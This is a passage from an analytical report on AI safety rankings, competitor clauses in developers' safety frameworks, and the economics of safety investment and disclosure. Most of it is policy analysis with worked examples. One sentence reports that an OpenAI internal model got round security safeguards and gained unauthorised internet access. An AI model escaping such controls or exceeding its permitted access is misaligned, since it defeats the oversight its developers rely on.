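| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded |

The AI Safety Index's low grades fit the institute's claim that it doesn't grade on a curve. In existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities, six of the nine companies got an F and none did better than a D+. Unlike the index, AILuminate has a rule that guarantees at least two small open models a Good or better, however unsafe all such models are.

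Comparisons between companies could still influence the experts' grades. Each expert saw evidence on several companies at once, and a safety policy that looks adequate on its own may look weak beside a better one. In its summaries, the institute also praises companies in comparative terms, calling Anthropic's transparency "industry-leading" and Z.ai more open than its Chinese peers. This doesn't show that comparisons affected any grade. The institute could test for an effect by giving some experts the evidence on only one company and checking whether they grade it differently from experts who see several.

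A grade can also change for reasons unrelated to any company's conduct. The Summer 2026 edition added one new expert and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. OpenAI's score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, so its drop from C+ to C may reflect a tiny change in its score. That would make the grade less precise, but it wouldn't make it relative.

### Whether readers see grades or a ranking

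A company can rise in rank while its letter grade stays the same. Of the eight companies that appear in both editions, Alibaba Cloud had the lowest grade in Winter 2025, a D−. In Summer 2026 it got a D− again but ranked sixth of the eight, because xAI and DeepSeek had fallen below it.

The Future of Life Institute encourages both absolute and relative readings of its results. In its key findings, it reports that three companies failed, which is an absolute result. It also says that Meta rose "from 6th to 4th place", that xAI dropped from fourth to seventh, and that Mistral came "dead last".

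News coverage can strengthen the comparison. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, called Anthropic the safest AI company in the world and wrote that it "tops the rankings again". Its grade was only a C+, but that was the best of the nine. Krishan also reported an absolute result, that the industry was flunking on existential safety. One newsletter can't show how most readers use the index, let alone whether customers act on it.

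Some customers will probably use the AI Safety Index as a ranking, because they want to know which AI model is safest. Artificial Analysis presents its scores as a leaderboard partly to help customers choose between models. A customer could instead set a minimum grade and then choose on price or quality. If the minimum were a D+ on the AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta would all qualify, and an improvement by one wouldn't disqualify another. If the customer chose the company with the highest score, only Anthropic would qualify, and OpenAI would have to beat 2.66 to win the business. Each improvement by Anthropic would raise the score OpenAI needed, even though the institute's experts had graded both companies on an absolute scale.

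## Safety rules that depend on what competitors do

In the examples so far, a professor, regulator or customer sets the standard. AI developers also set standards for themselves by publishing safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they will look for in their models and the safeguards they will adopt in response. Anthropic published the first one and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

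Some frameworks include a competitor clause, which lets a developer change its safeguards in response to what a rival has done. The most controversial kind lets the developer lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards.

Such a clause works much like the free points in Garivaltis's exam. Suppose Ash promises to keep its safeguards at 80 out of 100 but allows itself to match Birch if Birch is lower. When Birch is at 60, Ash can keep its promise with 60, as if it had received 20 free points. If Birch improves to 70, Ash loses 10 of those points and has to work harder. Birch's effort therefore has a negative spillover on Ash, and the two developers' efforts are complements. In the exam, however, a student's own poor score makes the curve more generous, whereas Ash's free points depend only on Birch.

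### Match, exceed and undercut

How much harm these clauses do depends on how far each developer may fall relative to its rival. Suppose Ash and Birch both have a standard of 80, both have a competitor clause, and both do the least their rules allow. If t is the rival's level, each developer's own level is

s = min(80, t + k),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The margin k is the distance a developer must keep above its rival, and it is negative if the developer may go below. Three values of k give very different results (an original derivation, not a published finding):

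| Clause | k | Ash's minimum when Birch is at 60 | Levels at which both can stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the rival | 0 | 60 | Any common level from 0 to 80 |
| Exceed the rival by 5 | 5 | 65 | 80 only |
| Undercut the rival by 5 | −5 | 55 | 0 only |

With match clauses, neither developer has to move when both are at the same level, so any shared level is an equilibrium. With exceed clauses, Ash and Birch can't both be five points above each other, so below 80 at least one of them always has to improve. With undercut clauses, at least one of them is always allowed to cut further until both reach zero.

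Suppose both start at 80 and Birch slips to 60 because of a rushed launch. Under match clauses, Ash also drops to 60. Birch's own rule now requires only 60, so Birch has no need to recover, and a temporary lapse becomes permanent. Under exceed clauses, Ash drops only to 65, Birch then has to reach 70 and Ash 75, and soon both are back at 80. Undercut clauses lower safeguards without any lapse. Ash cuts to 75, Birch cuts to 70, and so on, and after 17 revisions neither has any safeguards left.

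Match clauses allow so many equilibria because each developer's level rises one-for-one with its rival's, as it did under the pass mark set at the average.

An exceed clause works only if its margin is larger than the developers' errors in estimating each other's safeguards. If Ash and Birch each underestimate the other's safeguards by six points, each believes it is five points ahead when it is one point behind. Both clauses then work as undercut clauses, and both developers' safeguards gradually fall to zero.

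The effect of an exceed clause also depends on which rival it refers to. Suppose there is a third developer, Cedar, which has no clause and stays at 20. Ash and Birch both stay at 80 if each has to exceed its strongest rival by five points, but both fall to 25 if each has to exceed only its weakest. So even an exceed clause can let two careful developers fall most of the way to the level of the least careful company in the industry, if that is the company it refers to.

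### Anthropic's three commitments

Anthropic's framework did not originally centre on comparisons with competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptably low. GovAI notes that the first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

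In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide recommendations alone. Instead, it makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | Commitment | Will Anthropic delay its own work? |
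|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety argument | Meet or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it does |
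| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to meet or exceed it | Not necessarily |

A model counts as "highly capable" here if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which means either that AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that automation has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.

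None of these commitments directly allows Anthropic to weaken a safeguard. When Anthropic leads, the standard is fixed. The promise to keep up with careful competitors is a match clause, but it applies only when all of them are already careful, so matching them can't leave Anthropic with a low standard. The promise to copy a better safeguard can only raise Anthropic's standard, and it depends on the best competitor rather than the worst.

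Neither promise to delay applies if a competitor will soon have a highly capable model and can't make a strong case that it is safe, because Anthropic is then no longer clearly ahead and its competitors aren't all careful. This is also the case in which holding back would most disadvantage a company. Anthropic writes that it would still "strongly consider" pausing in situations the commitments don't cover, but it has not promised to.

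Even in that gap, Anthropic bases its minimum on its own plans rather than on matching or slightly exceeding the weak rival. These plans include maintaining or improving its current protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons, and monitoring its internal AI development much more closely once models are highly capable. Some plans are firmer than others, and Anthropic calls the goals in its separate safety roadmap public targets rather than hard commitments.

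The policy's more detailed disclosure rules apply when the risk from the whole industry's systems is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by a *marginal risk* argument, meaning that its models add relatively little to the danger that others create anyway. In its published risk report, Anthropic must then compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small.

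These rules don't stop a decline, but they make one harder to hide. A reader could at least learn that Anthropic had gone ahead because of its competitors.

The commitments for highly capable models may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had already found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had crossed their early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. But even if a highly capable model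 is imminent, the leader's commitment requires Anthropic to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close.

### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI added its clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI wrote that if another developer of frontier AI (the most advanced models) releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It attached four conditions:

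- It must rigorously confirm that the risks in the industry have actually changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

The last condition makes this an exceed clause. If every developer had one like it, applied it honestly and measured the others' safeguards accurately, the clauses alone could not lead all of them to lower their safeguards. But OpenAI doesn't specify a margin, and a release by any one frontier developer can trigger the clause. If Cedar releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 20, OpenAI could set its own at 21 and still be above Cedar.

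The condition about overall risk therefore has to be the main limit on these adjustments. How well it works depends on whether OpenAI considers each adjustment separately. Ten cuts that each add a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of a disaster might seem too small to be meaningful individually, but together they would add a whole point. OpenAI could avoid this by comparing every new adjustment with its original requirements rather than with the last revision.

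Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the clause applies. The Future of Life Institute has recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews its safeguards.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind stated its condition in more general terms. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that they would protect society only if all relevant organisations offered similar protection, and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This is closest to a match clause, but it has no precise trigger, and the condition itself sets no minimum level for Google DeepMind's safeguards.

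Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, built the comparison with competitors into its definition of risk. Meta promised to stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, such as a particular kind of biological attack, and Meta could not reduce the risk. Suppose Birch has already released a model that makes the attack possible. A Meta model with the same ability would no longer uniquely enable the attack, so Meta's promise to stop would not apply, even though its model would be as dangerous as before. Meta could reach this conclusion without considering Birch's safeguards.

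Both companies have since updated their frameworks. In its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute still recommended that Google DeepMind reverse its "backsliding" on commitments to pause, and it listed Meta among the companies that had weakened or dropped such commitments.

### Does one careful developer make a difference?

The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, and that some had cited what competitors might do. They called this a "moving goalpost", argued that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and want Anthropic to restore its old promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that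 concern. That is a reason for caution about the word "undermined", but the companies' own texts show that the promises changed.

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the danger to society depends on all developers together. It said that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

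The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains the new version of Anthropic's policy. Its writer, who takes "significant responsibility" for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. The writer also accepts that Anthropic had given people the impression that it was bound to pause even if other developers did not. Because the policy allowed for revision, the change is less of a reversal than it looks, but a company that has to rewrite a public promise to get out of it faces worse consequences than one whose promise never applied.

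Whether Anthropic's argument is right depends partly on how the harm would happen. In an illustration with invented numbers, Ash and Birch each have either strong or weak safeguards. In one version, an attacker looks for the least protected model, and the chance of a successful attack is 4% if any model has weak safeguards and 1% if none does. In the other, each model independently has a 4% chance of causing a disastrous accident if its safeguards are weak and a 1% chance if they are strong.

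| Safeguards | Risk if attackers choose the weakest model | Risk from independent accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Ash and Birch both strong | 1% | 2.0% |
| Ash strong, Birch weak | 4% | 5.0% |
| Ash and Birch both weak | 4% | 7.8% |

If attackers can choose which developer's model to use, Ash's strong safeguards achieve nothing while Birch's are weak. If accidents are independent, Ash's safeguards still cut the total risk from 7.8% to 5.0%. So a competitor's weak safeguards are a much better excuse for relaxing protections against misuse than protections against a developer's own model going wrong.

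If Ash pauses completely and withdraws its model, only Birch's 4% chance of an accident remains. But if all of Ash's customers switch to Birch, and the heavier use doubles Birch's risk, the total risk is 8%, slightly higher than before the pause. Anthropic's argument relies on effects of this kind, but their size is an empirical question that the existence of competitors doesn't settle.

The column for attackers also shows how individually sensible decisions can leave everyone worse off. When both developers have strong safeguards, the risk would rise from 1% to 4% if either weakened them, so neither can claim that doing so would be harmless. Once Birch has weakened its safeguards, Ash can truthfully say that weakening its own would add no risk. After that, neither can reduce the risk by improving alone, so it stays at 4% even though both know that 1% is possible. A clause that tests only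 whether each company's own change raises the total risk would permit Ash's move and give neither company a reason to strengthen its safeguards again.

### Promises that depend on everyone else

By the summer of 2026, the companies had started asking for a coordinated slowdown. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development, and OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The Future of Life Institute objected that every such call depended on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time and on the same verifiable terms. No company had offered to pause first, and none had specified what would start or end a pause or who would decide.

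In July, Axios ran the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If the developers mean what they have written, their problem is a little easier than a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that would slow down as long as its rivals did is more like a Johns Hopkins student who was content to stay outside the exam room while everyone else did. Such a developer needs confidence that its rivals will hold back and a way to find out quickly if they don't.

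Mutual conditions can also be designed to make developers more careful. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer pauses some of its work, and other developers are told and pause related work too. They resume only after meeting safety thresholds. A rival's dangerous model is then a reason to stop, whereas under a competitor clause such as OpenAI's it can be a reason to relax safety rules. However, because a failed test would hold up the whole industry, a developer might face pressure not to look very hard for dangerous capabilities. In the scheme's simplest version, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure.

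Developers have also slowed down without waiting for an agreement. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model until at least January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described this as a proactive decision rather than a response to an incident. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

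These delays are evidence against the assumption that developers do only the minimum. Neither company had an agreement with its rivals, and both acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the delay is at least six weeks and that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher after the announcement. This suggests investors didn't expect the delay to do serious damage, although other news may also have affected the price that morning. A six-week delay also doesn't show what Anthropic would do if a pause threatened its place at the frontier.

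In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks a full halt would be neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He prefers what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts a good practice and others copy it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice.

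If recruits and customers reward the developer that is slightly more careful, Ash and Birch would each have a reason to exceed the other even where no rule demands it, and both could rise from a low common level that a match clause would have allowed. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and he gives no figures for how often it works. He also accepts that competition produces a race to the bottom, and that staying ahead gives Anthropic more influence but speeds up the whole field.

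### Relative standards in the law

Laws can also involve comparisons between developers. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, refers to other models and to the state of the art.

Normally, a developer that signs the chapter must bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as run its own tests. It may skip the independent evaluation of a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. Broadly, this means the new model must not create a materially different route to harm, must not score higher than the reference model on quick tests of the relevant dangerous abilities, and must have no known difference likely to increase the risk.

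A developer can't use this rule to justify weaker safeguards by citing a competitor's dangerous model, even though the rule resembles a match clause. The developer must know the reference model in detail, which in practice favours its own earlier models and models with open weights. It must also have no good reason to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. A successful comparison saves some testing, but the developer must still keep the new model's risks acceptable.

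A state-of-the-art requirement is a different kind of moving standard. Developers that sign the chapter have to use evaluation methods that are at least state-of-the-art, so when somebody invents a better test, all of them may have to adopt it. The standard can rise with the best work in the field, but it doesn't have to fall when a competitor tests carelessly, because the better method still exists. A developer that publishes a better method still has a negative spillover on its rivals by raising their costs, but the public gets more thorough testing in return.

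American state laws rely more on companies' own documents. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as well as for the EU's law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A developer whose framework contained a competitor clause could in principle relax its safeguards and still be following the framework. Anthropic addresses SB 53's requirements in a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI similarly has a separate document for the EU, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and continues to use its Preparedness Framework alongside it.

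A law could also set a fixed minimum that no competitor clause can override. Amodei argues that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further. With a legal minimum of 50, match clauses would leave Ash and Birch somewhere between 50 and 80, and undercut clauses would take them down to 50 instead of zero. The law would also raise Cedar from 20 to 50. If Ash and Birch only had to exceed their weakest rival by five points, they would both be at 55 instead of 25.

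## What publication does to rewards and participation

MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, and the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index, can give a developer a poor grade, but they can't fine it or take its model off the market. In Garivaltis's exam, a student knows what a point is worth because the professor turns it into a grade. But the value of a published safety score to a developer depends entirely on how customers, journalists, employees and courts respond to it, and not all of them care which developer ranked first.

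### What a good score is worth

Rank matters to customers who want the safest model, but not to those who only set a minimum grade. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index provides some indirect evidence about customers, although it measures disclosure, not safety. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how openly they describe their models, from training data to risk evaluations. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which fits the idea that business customers reward openness. But these companies may also have less to hide. Copyright lawsuits give several developers a reason to keep quiet about their training data, and some may treat their computing resources as a trade secret.

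Developers publish more about what their models can do than about what can go wrong. Of the 13 companies, 12 published capability evaluations, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in the benchmark results that leading developers report. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help to sell a model, whereas a published risk could help an injured customer sue. Publishing even a fairly good safety result can therefore hurt a developer.

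Press coverage makes rank matter more, especially for the lowest-ranked developers. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported on the Winter 2025 AI Safety Index under a headline that named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI as having "some of the worst grades possible".

Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid a particularly low rank but gain little from a high one. The researchers scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) landed in the middle of the index. If the suspicion is right, each gain in standing is worth less than the one before, and by Clark and Oswald's rule these companies should try harder when a rival improves. But the five may have clustered for other reasons. They face similar lawsuits and sell similar products, and DeepSeek and Alibaba also landed in the middle.

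Employees and recruits compare employers, as Amodei describes in his account of a race to the top, so a company's rank probably matters to them. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey already affects companies' internal discussions, though he has an interest in believing that.

Of the rewards a developer can gain, legal standing depends least on rank. California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own published framework, so a rival's better framework doesn't affect whether the developer complies. A state-of-the-art requirement, like the one in the EU's code, is an exception because rivals' improvements can raise the standard a developer must meet.

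### Safety investment in a competitive market

One company's safety work can hurt another even if nobody publishes a ranking. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs but occasionally gives a customer bad legal advice, and the agency, not the provider, pays the fine or loses the customer's trust.

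The game has four stages:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in making the model safer.
2. It bargains with each firm over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much extra safety training to pay for.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

Tsoy measures safety investment in training examples. If the provider collects n of them (counting the model's initial safety as one) and firm i collects kᵢ, then each unit the firm sells costs it

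cᵢ = a + b/(kᵢ + n^ρ)^β,

plus the fee. Here a is the unit cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the penalty for a lack of safety training, and β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as examples accumulate. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general examples are less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own.

A firm's profit from sales depends on the square of the quantity it sells, which falls with its own costs and rises with its rivals' costs. When a rival makes its chatbot safer, the rival's costs fall and it wins some of the firm's business. The rival's effort therefore has a negative spillover, but in Tsoy's solution it doesn't discourage the firm. As long as the provider hasn't already done enough, each firm tops up the total, kᵢ + n^ρ, to

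(βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β)),

where λ is the cost of an example and A measures how much the firm's profit falls when its unit cost rises. Rivals' safety investment doesn't appear in the formula.

It drops out because Tsoy assumes that the language model and its safety training change costs only slightly, and uses an approximation that ignores small interactions. The exact profit formula leaves a weak discouraging effect. To illustrate this with an example that is not from Tsoy, suppose two firms sell fairly similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the market size is 1,000, and each firm's unit cost, including the fee, is 0.20. Each firm earns 102.4, and cutting its unit cost by another 0.01 would add 3.44. If the rival's safety work lowers the rival's unit cost to 0.16, the firm's profit falls by 3.3%, to 99.0, but its gain from the same cut falls by only 1.7%, to 3.38. The gain falls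 because the firm now sells fewer units, so a saving on each unit is worth less.

Competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because part of each firm's gain comes at its rivals' expense. With the two firms above, a small saving is worth about a third more to the firm that makes it than to both firms together. Tsoy also compares the firms' investment with the level that would maximise market welfare, which includes consumers' benefit from the products but not the harm they suffer in accidents. If products are as similar as in the example, firms also exceed this level when there are eight or more of them. Counting the harm could raise or lower the ideal level, because safer firms also sell more, which creates more opportunities for accidents.

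The provider may invest too little because its work benefits every firm that uses the model, but its fees recover only part of that benefit. The firms would gain as a group by paying it to do more, but each bargains separately. Although the spillover to firms is positive, the provider's work substitutes for their own. If a firm wants the equivalent of 100 of its own examples, it adds 40 when the provider's work is worth 60, but only 20 when that work is worth 80.

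In this model, regulators can raise safety investment by setting a minimum above what the market would deliver. If they set it too high, firms may stop using the provider's AI model, or the provider may leave the market.

Tsoy's main model has only one provider, which corresponds to a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. In an appendix, Tsoy sketches a market with several providers, where firms' threats to switch lower fees but don't change how much the providers invest in safety. This gives some reason to think a rival's safety work wouldn't discourage a developer, but the argument is informal, and the firms respond to the cost of accidents, not to published grades. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the most likely to affect developers that had nothing to do with the accident.

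### When a rival's safety work helps

An AI developer could suffer from a rival's accident if customers lost trust in AI or a government restricted the whole industry, whereas a student loses nothing when a classmate fails and may gain.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. The government may have judged each model on its own abilities, so these cases don't prove that one developer's problems spread to another.

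The shared risk adds a term to a developer's payoff:

payoff = R(s − b) − C(x) − pL,

where p is the probability of a crackdown on the industry and L is what a crackdown would cost the developer. When Cedar's model becomes safer, a relative bar b rises, which hurts Birch, but p falls, which helps it. Suppose that an evaluator pays 3 for each point above the average of the three developers. A one-point gain by Cedar then costs Birch 1. If a crackdown would cost Birch 500, and Cedar's extra point makes one less likely by 0.3 percentage points, Birch also saves 1.5. Overall, Birch gains 0.5 from Cedar's effort.

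If the net spillover is positive and efforts are complements, Milgrom and Roberts's theorem implies that every developer prefers the equilibrium with the most effort, so developers no longer disagree with the public about which equilibrium is best. A joint boycott would also be less attractive, because it would expose all the developers to the risk they had created.

Whether shared risk makes developers' safety efforts complements depends on what triggers the crackdown. The following example, also original to this report, has only two developers, and a crackdown would cost Birch 1,000. Birch can cut its own chance of an accident from 4% to 1%, and accidents are independent.

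| What sets off the crackdown | Value of Birch's improvement if Cedar's risk is 20% | Value if Cedar's risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| An accident at either developer | 24 | 28.5 |
| Accidents at both developers | 6 | 1.5 |

If one accident is enough to trigger a government crackdown, Birch's care is partly wasted when Cedar is careless, because Cedar may bring on the crackdown anyway. A safer Cedar therefore gives Birch more reason to be careful. If the government acts only after both have accidents, a safer Cedar makes Birch's precautions less necessary.

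Publishing scores may weaken developers' shared interest in safety. If customers and politicians can't tell Birch from Cedar, an accident at Cedar damages both. But if published scores show Birch well ahead, Birch may keep its customers and even win some of Cedar's. Publication could therefore give Birch more reason to care about its standing and less reason to care about Cedar's safety.

### Why silence should look bad

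Publication also gives developers a new choice about whether to let the public see their results. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, separately argued in 1981 that if buyers treat silence as bad news, every seller but the worst does better by disclosing. By that reasoning, nearly all developers should disclose their results.

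In a hypothetical example, five developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Each knows its own score and can publish it for free or say nothing, but it can't publish a false one. Buyers know the five scores but not which developer has which, and they pay a developer more the higher they expect its score to be.

| Scores of the silent developers | Score buyers expect from each of them | Who gains by publishing |
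|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 90 and 70 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 30, 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | nobody |

The two best developers publish because they don't want buyers to mistake them for average ones. That lowers the average of those still silent, which gives the developer that scored 50 a reason to publish, and then the one that scored 30. The last developer gains nothing by publishing, but buyers can work out its score anyway. Economists call this process unravelling.

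Under these conditions, a rival's improvement shouldn't lead any developer to withhold its score. If the developer that scored 50 improves to 95, the one that scored 30 still does better by publishing than by letting buyers confuse it with the one that scored 10.

### Where the disclosure argument fails

Unravelling stops early if publishing is costly. Suppose buyers pay 1 for each point they expect a developer to have scored, and publishing costs a developer 15 in staff time and legal risk. The developer that scored 50 still publishes, because leaving the silent group raises its price by 20. Publishing would raise the price of the developer that scored 30 by only 10, so it stays silent alongside the one that scored 10, and buyers can't tell them apart.

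The argument also fails in several other cases:

- Buyers don't know whether a silent developer has a score to hide. It may never have run the test.
- Buyers don't notice that a developer is missing, or don't care about safety enough to ask why.
- Nobody can check the published scores, so bad developers can claim good ones.
- Buyers disagree about what makes a good score. Mistral told Axios that the AI Safety Index penalises open models like its own, whose users can build in the safety controls they need. A buyer who agrees won't read much into Mistral's failure to answer the survey.

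Rank-based rewards create another exception, in which a rival's improvement can make a developer withdraw. Suppose buyers choose only the developer with the highest published score. Birch, which scored 72, gains by publishing if its best rival scored 70. If that rival improves to 80, Birch's score no longer wins it any business, so even a small cost of publishing would make it stop.

A developer also hides less by staying silent if the evaluator can score it without its help. The Future of Life Institute graded all nine companies in its Summer 2026 index, whether or not they answered its survey, so ignoring the survey wasn't equivalent to withdrawing from AILuminate. In 2025, 16 of the companies that researchers contacted for Stanford's index sent in no report on themselves. Wan and colleagues chose six of these for their importance to the industry, including Anthropic and xAI, and scored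 them using public information. The other ten, including Apple and Microsoft, got no score.

### Who takes part

One of MLCommons' results pages for AILuminate lists three systems that met the requirements for inclusion but have no grade: xAI's Grok 3 preview, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS and NVIDIA's Llama 3.3 49b Nemotron Super. MLCommons says the providers either prohibited benchmarking or asked it to leave out their results, but doesn't say which provider did which. Three other systems on the page have grades, one Very Good and two Good.

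As many systems are missing as were graded, so it seems unlikely that the missing ones all deserved the lowest grade, as readers could assume if unravelling were complete. A provider that bans benchmarking may not know how its system would score. The disclosure argument does require readers to know which systems are missing, however, and MLCommons at least names them.

These withdrawals probably had little to do with competition between large developers. AILuminate's reference comes from small open models, so improvements to other companies' large models couldn't have lowered the three systems' grades. None of the three is a small open model, so their withdrawal didn't change the reference for other systems.

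In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies (74%) that the researchers contacted for Stanford's transparency index submitted reports on themselves. In 2025, seven of 23 (30%) did, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Part of the drop came from inviting more companies. All nine companies that the researchers scored in both years submitted reports in 2024, and all but Anthropic and Mistral did so again in 2025.

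Of the companies that declined in 2025, one told Wan and colleagues that it didn't consider itself an AI developer, one that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, and one that its team was too busy. The second reason is surprising, since companies that sell to businesses took the top three places. Wan and colleagues don't report any company mentioning a rival. Companies might be reluctant to admit that they left because they expected to look bad beside a competitor, but the staff time that disclosure takes is a real burden, of the kind that stops unravelling.

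The timing of Anthropic's and Mistral's decisions is consistent with discouragement, since both companies had seen the average score rise from 37 to 58 between the first two editions. But the researchers made the test harder in 2025 by replacing or revising all but nine of the 100 indicators, and the average fell to about 41. A company could have expected a lower score even if no rival had improved. The index also awards points for a company's own disclosures, so one company's openness could lower another company's rank but not its score.

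Not submitting a report may have lowered Mistral's score more than Anthropic's. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Anthropic's by five. OpenAI and Meta submitted reports and lost 14 and 29 points. Wan and colleagues sent draft scores to all 13 companies, whether or not they had submitted reports, and gave them a chance to respond. Final scores were 9.7 points higher than the drafts on average, mostly because companies had corrected or added to their disclosures. Engaging with the evaluator was therefore worthwhile for companies that cared about their score.

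The index also prompted some companies to disclose more, for example about how they protect their models' weights from theft. Eight of the 13 now publish information on this. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the US government they would protect their weights had published nothing about it by the end of 2024.

The same company may cooperate with one evaluator and ignore another. The following table shows whether the five American companies in the AI Safety Index submitted their own reports to Stanford and answered the Future of Life Institute's survey:

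| Company | Report to Stanford, 2025 | Survey, Winter 2025 | Survey, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | no | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | yes |
| Meta | yes | no | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes |
| xAI | no | yes | no |

In 2025, Meta reported to Stanford but not to the institute, while Anthropic and xAI did the reverse. A developer that no longer expected to compare well with its rivals would have little reason to report to one and not the other. Differences in the questions, the workload or the relationship with the evaluator are more likely explanations.

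### Whether rivals drove xAI away

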